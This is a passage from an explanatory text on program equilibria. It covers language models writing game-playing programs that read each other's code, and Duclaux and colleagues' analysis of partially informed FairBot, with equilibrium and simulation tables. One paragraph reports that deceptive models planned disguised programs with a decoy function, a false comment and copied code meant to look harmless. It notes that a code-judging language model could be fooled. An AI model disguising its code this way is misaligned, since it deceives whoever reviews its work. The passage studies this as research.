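The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and mostly turned into versions of tit-for-tat. The models still adapted to each other by rewriting their programs between matches. Another model judged only 9.9% of the programs in later matches to be unrelated to the opponent's previous program. These results are therefore better evidence about repeated play than about programs that have to decide from the code alone.

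Only the deceptive models often wrote programs that seemed mainly intended to mislead. In one Coin Game match, a model identified that its opponent always followed a simple greedy rule. It planned a program that would look like an ordinary greedy program but would predict the opponent's next step and choose the best response. The plan included an unused decoy function, a false comment, and code copied from the opponent so that it would look "harmless and familiar".

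The finished program predicted the opponent's step, but it contained neither the decoy nor the comment. One likely reason is that the coding instructions did not allow comments. A careful reader could have seen what the program did. FairBot would not need to detect such a disguise, since it needs a proof of what the opponent does, but a language model that judges code by its appearance might be fooled.

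Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner came closer to testing whether independently written programs can recognise each other. They asked two instances of DeepSeek-V3, which could not coordinate, to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, using tools such as keyword searches. In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated in 305 of 306 cases.

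This shows that programs with different code can keep cooperating, but not that they did so because they recognised each other's code. The same model wrote both programs from the same prompt, which suggested cooperating at first and playing tit-for-tat when the code comparison was inconclusive. Two programs that followed this advice would cooperate in every round even if all their comparisons were inconclusive.

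## Programs with only partial knowledge of the opponent's code

Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that search for proofs but have only approximate information about which program they are playing. These programs have less information than FairBot, which reads its opponent's complete source code, but more than a threshold program, which receives only a single number. Concern about collusion between AI agents motivated the work, but the model applies to any two programs.

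### A probability for each possible opponent

Both players choose from the same library, a finite list of programs that they both know. Each program receives a belief instead of the opponent's source code. The belief assigns a probability to every program in the library and can depend on which program the opponent submitted. With full information, it gives that program a probability of 1. With no information, it is the same whatever the opponent submitted.

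The partially informed FairBot has a caution level α between 0 and 1:

```
input: a probability for each program in the library
for each program with a probability above 0:
    search for a proof that it cooperates if it knows it is facing this program
add up the probabilities of the programs for which there is a proof
if the total is at least α:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

Other programs work the same way. Each one checks what its fully informed version would do against every candidate, and cooperates if the candidates that version would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α.

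Suppose the library contains only FairBot and DefectBot, and the belief always gives 70% to the actual opponent and 30% to the other program. FairBot can prove that FairBot cooperates, but not that DefectBot does. The total is therefore 70% when it faces a copy and 30% when it faces DefectBot. With G = 3, this leads to the following results:

| FairBot's caution | Against a copy | Against DefectBot |
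|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | Cooperates and gets 3 | Cooperates and gets 0 |
| Above 0.3, up to 0.7 | Cooperates and gets 3 | Defects and gets 1 |
| Above 0.7 | Defects and gets 1 | Defects and gets 1 |

DefectBot can exploit this FairBot if the FairBot's caution is 0.3 or lower. No program can exploit Barasz and colleagues' original FairBot, because its proof is about the program it is actually playing. The new FairBot's proofs are also correct, but they are about candidate programs, and the actual opponent may not be one of the candidates that cooperate.

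The proofs also assume that the candidate knows which program it is facing, but the real opponent has only a belief about this. Suppose two FairBots have caution levels of 0.5 and 0.8, and each receives a belief that its opponent is FairBot with 70% probability. The first cooperates and the second defects, so the less cautious program gets 0 even though its belief gave the most weight to the correct kind of opponent.

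### Changes that the opponent cannot see

Partial information is useless if players can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent sees. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if any program the player might submit can be replaced by another from the library that takes a given action on receiving a given belief, and that gives the opponent's program the same belief as the original did. Such a replacement must exist for every action and every belief the player's program might receive.

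They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the ordinary game without programs. The theorem covers pure equilibria, in which neither player chooses a program at random. The proof is short:

1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, and player 2's program plays some action a.
2. Player 1 can switch to an undetectable replacement that plays the best reply to a.
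3. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays a.
4. The switch cannot raise player 1's payoff, because the original pair was an equilibrium. Player 1's program must therefore already have been playing a best reply to a.
5. The same argument applies to player 2, so the two actions are a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game.

Conversely, players can reach any pure Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game by submitting programs that ignore their beliefs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

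In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if even one player has undetectable deviations, both players defect in every pure equilibrium. That player defects by steps 1 to 4. The other player also defects, because cooperating would earn 0 and DefectBot guarantees at least 1.

The same argument applies to coarse signals. The threshold game's signal fails when it rounds down because some defections are then undetectable, whereas the one-bit signal in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* reveals every switch.

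Tests have the same weakness if a program can tell them apart from the real game, because a player can then change the program's behaviour on every other input without being noticed.

### Eight programs with full information

To find out what happens between no information and full information, Duclaux and colleagues used a library of eight programs. They took DBot, OBot and EBot from the 2013 LessWrong tournament. With full information and large enough proof budgets, the programs behave as follows:

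| Program | Rule | Programs it cooperates with |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | All eight |
| DefectBot | Always defects | None |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the opponent does against CooperateBot | CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, OBot, FairBot, CupodBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot | All except CooperateBot and DBot |
| OBot | Cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | CooperateBot |
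| EBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a simple simulator | TitForTatBot, OBot, EBot, FairBot, CupodBot |
| FairBot | Cooperates if it proves that the opponent cooperates | CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, FairBot |
| CupodBot | Defects if it proves that the opponent defects | CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, DBot, EBot, FairBot |

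An earlier paper, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, had found many cooperative equilibria in a game with nine programs and full information. In the eight-program game, players can also choose their programs at random. It has 21 extreme equilibria, which are the ones that are not blends of other equilibria. They fall into three groups:

- In 16 of them, both players always cooperate and get 3 each.
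- In one, each player submits CooperateBot half of the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both programs cooperate in 11 out of 18 games, and each player expects 2.5.
- In the other four, both players always defect and get 1 each.

The fully cooperative equilibria use only CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and FairBot, which all cooperate with one another. The players must mix these programs so that no other program can exploit the mixture. Given the payoffs, this requires both players to submit FairBot with a probability of at least 1/9, but neither CooperateBot nor TitForTatBot appears in every such equilibrium.

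By the 1/G condition, TitForTatBot and FairBot must together make up at least a third of the mixture to deter DefectBot. TitForTatBot cannot make up that third alone, because OBot exploits it. OBot gets 4 against TitForTatBot, 3 against CooperateBot and 1 against FairBot, so FairBot must be at least half as common as TitForTatBot. The smallest possible share for FairBot is therefore 1/9, with 2/9 TitForTatBot and 2/3 CooperateBot.

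Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but all 1,000 populations that Duclaux and colleagues simulated with this library reached full cooperation. Programs met at random, and a program became more common whenever it earned more than the population average. FairBot ended with a share of at least 15% in every population, and in 955 of them it coexisted with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

### From similarity to beliefs

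With partial information, programs that resemble the actual opponent get more of the probability. Duclaux and colleagues measured resemblance in two ways. The behavioural distance between two programs is the number of opponents, out of eight, that they treat differently under full information. The syntactic distance is the smallest number of structural parts one would have to insert, delete or relabel to turn one program's code into the other's, divided by the size of the larger program.

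The two measures can give very different results. The code of CooperateBot and DefectBot differs only in the name of the action, but they treat all eight opponents differently, which is the greatest possible behavioural distance. DefectBot and OBot have a behavioural distance of 1 because they differ only in how they treat CooperateBot.

Each candidate's probability under the belief is proportional to e^(−d/T), where d is the candidate's distance from the actual opponent and T is the temperature. All the candidates get similar probabilities when T is high, and nearly all the probability goes to the actual opponent when T is close to 0.

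For example, suppose that each extra unit of behavioural distance halves a candidate's probability. When FairBot faces a copy of itself, it assigns 50% to FairBot, 12.5% each to TitForTatBot, OBot and CupodBot, and 6.25% to DefectBot. EBot, CooperateBot and DBot share the rest. FairBot would cooperate with FairBot, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot, which together have 64% of the probability. Two FairBots therefore cooperate if their caution is 0.6, but defect if it is 0.7.

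### Measuring the level of information

The same temperature can produce very different beliefs under the two measures, so Duclaux and colleagues needed a common scale. They imagine drawing the opponent at random from the library and then drawing one program from the resulting belief. The information level t is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent that the second draw removes on average:

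t = 1 − (remaining uncertainty) / (initial uncertainty).

With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits. At t = 0.48, about 1.56 bits remain, roughly the uncertainty among three equally likely programs. In the example where each unit of distance halves the probability, t is about 0.35.

If the two signals have the same value of t, they remove the same amount of uncertainty on average, but they may leave different programs hard to tell apart. Confusing FairBot with DefectBot harms cooperation much more than confusing FairBot with TitForTatBot, which does little harm because FairBot would cooperate with both.

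The scale also understates what the programs could learn, because it measures the information in a single draw from the belief, while each program receives all the probabilities. The actual opponent is at distance 0 and every other program in this library is further away, so at any t above 0 the actual opponent has the highest probability, and a program could identify it by picking the most probable candidate. If every program did this, they would play as they do with full information.

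For the same reason, neither player has undetectable deviations at any t above 0. Each of the eight programs produces a different belief, so the opponent could in principle notice any switch. Cooperation fails at a low t because the programs use only the total probability of the candidates they would cooperate with, which they compare with α. The theorem does not cause these failures. The experiments therefore show how much information this rule needs.

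### Cooperation appears abruptly

Duclaux and colleagues increased t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and looked for equilibria at each step, with all the programs using the same caution. This table gives the lowest t at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

| Caution α | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
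| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more information to cooperate. At α = 1, they need complete information, because with anything less they assign some probability to the opponent being DefectBot. The syntactic signal supports cooperation at lower levels of information than the behavioural signal when α is 0.7 or less, but at higher levels when α is 0.8 or 0.9.

Once full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, it remains one at every higher t. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, but every simulated population reached full cooperation once that was possible. For example, with the behavioural signal and α = 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection, but at t = 0.48 all the simulated populations end up cooperating fully.

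Below these levels, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with the behavioural signal. In one of these ranges, t = 0.34 to 0.37 at α = 0.9, the populations kept cycling between CupodBot, FairBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, and both players cooperated in about a fifth of games.

When α = 0.8, cooperation appears at t = 0.48, even though two FairBots do not yet cooperate at that point. The distances show that the equilibrium depends on TitForTatBot, which already cooperates with its copies and with FairBot at slightly lower levels of information.

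Just below 0.48, FairBot exploits TitForTatBot. The programs that FairBot would cooperate with have a total probability slightly below 80%, so it defects and gets 4. At 0.48 their total passes 80%, so FairBot cooperates. No other program in the library can exploit TitForTatBot at 0.48 either, so two TitForTatBots are an equilibrium.

OBot would exploit TitForTatBot if TitForTatBot knew exactly which program it was facing. At t = 0.48, however, OBot looks so much like DefectBot that TitForTatBot assigns only about 75% probability to the candidates it would cooperate with, so it defects. Incomplete information therefore protects TitForTatBot from OBot.

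As t rises further, FairBot starts cooperating with its own copies at about 0.58. At about 0.68, OBot becomes distinct enough from DefectBot to exploit TitForTatBot again, but by then two FairBots can sustain full cooperation. Cooperation seems to increase smoothly with information, but the programs that support it change as t rises.

All of this assumes that every program uses the same α. As with the FairBots whose caution levels are 0.5 and 0.8, a mismatch can let one program exploit another. The experiments did not test how often this would happen.

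### Other libraries and unresolved proof lengths

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the full-information analysis with three other libraries:

| Library | Extreme equilibria | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven programs, without CupodBot | 21 | 100% |
| The original eight | 21 | 100% |
| Ten, with two "troll" programs | 35 | 97.5% |
| Twelve, with the trolls and two programs that prove if-then statements | 69 | 100% |

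The equilibria formed three groups in every library, with the same rates of mutual cooperation as before. But a few populations in the ten-program library got stuck near full defection. One of the trolls cooperates with everyone except FairBot, so DefectBot gets 4 against it and FairBot gets only 1. This can make FairBot so rare that it hardly ever meets a copy of itself to cooperate with.

The twelve-program library includes CIMCIC, which survived alongside FairBot in every population. Two copies of CIMCIC also form a fully cooperative equilibrium without FairBot, so FairBot's minimum share of 1/9 does not hold for this library. Adding the copy-only program to the original eight would also remove the minimum, since two copies of that program form an equilibrium without FairBot.

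Two results in the eight-program library also depend on the bounded consistency problem, the open question about proof lengths that affects PrudentBot. DBot and EBot cooperate with FairBot because FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects there only because its search for a proof fails, so it can cooperate with DBot or EBot only if it can prove that failure within its own budget. The results so far assume that no such proof is short enough, so FairBot defects against both programs and gets 4 against each.

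If the proofs fit, FairBot cooperates with DBot and EBot and gets 3. With full information, the fully cooperative equilibria stay the same, but two more equilibria with partial cooperation appear. Of the 1,000 simulated populations, 959 reach full cooperation, and the other 41 are still defecting when the simulation ends.

With this change, there is no longer a single sharp threshold. Populations still cooperate fully when t is high. But at the higher levels of caution, fully cooperative equilibria also appear over some ranges of low t, disappear as t rises, and return as it rises further.
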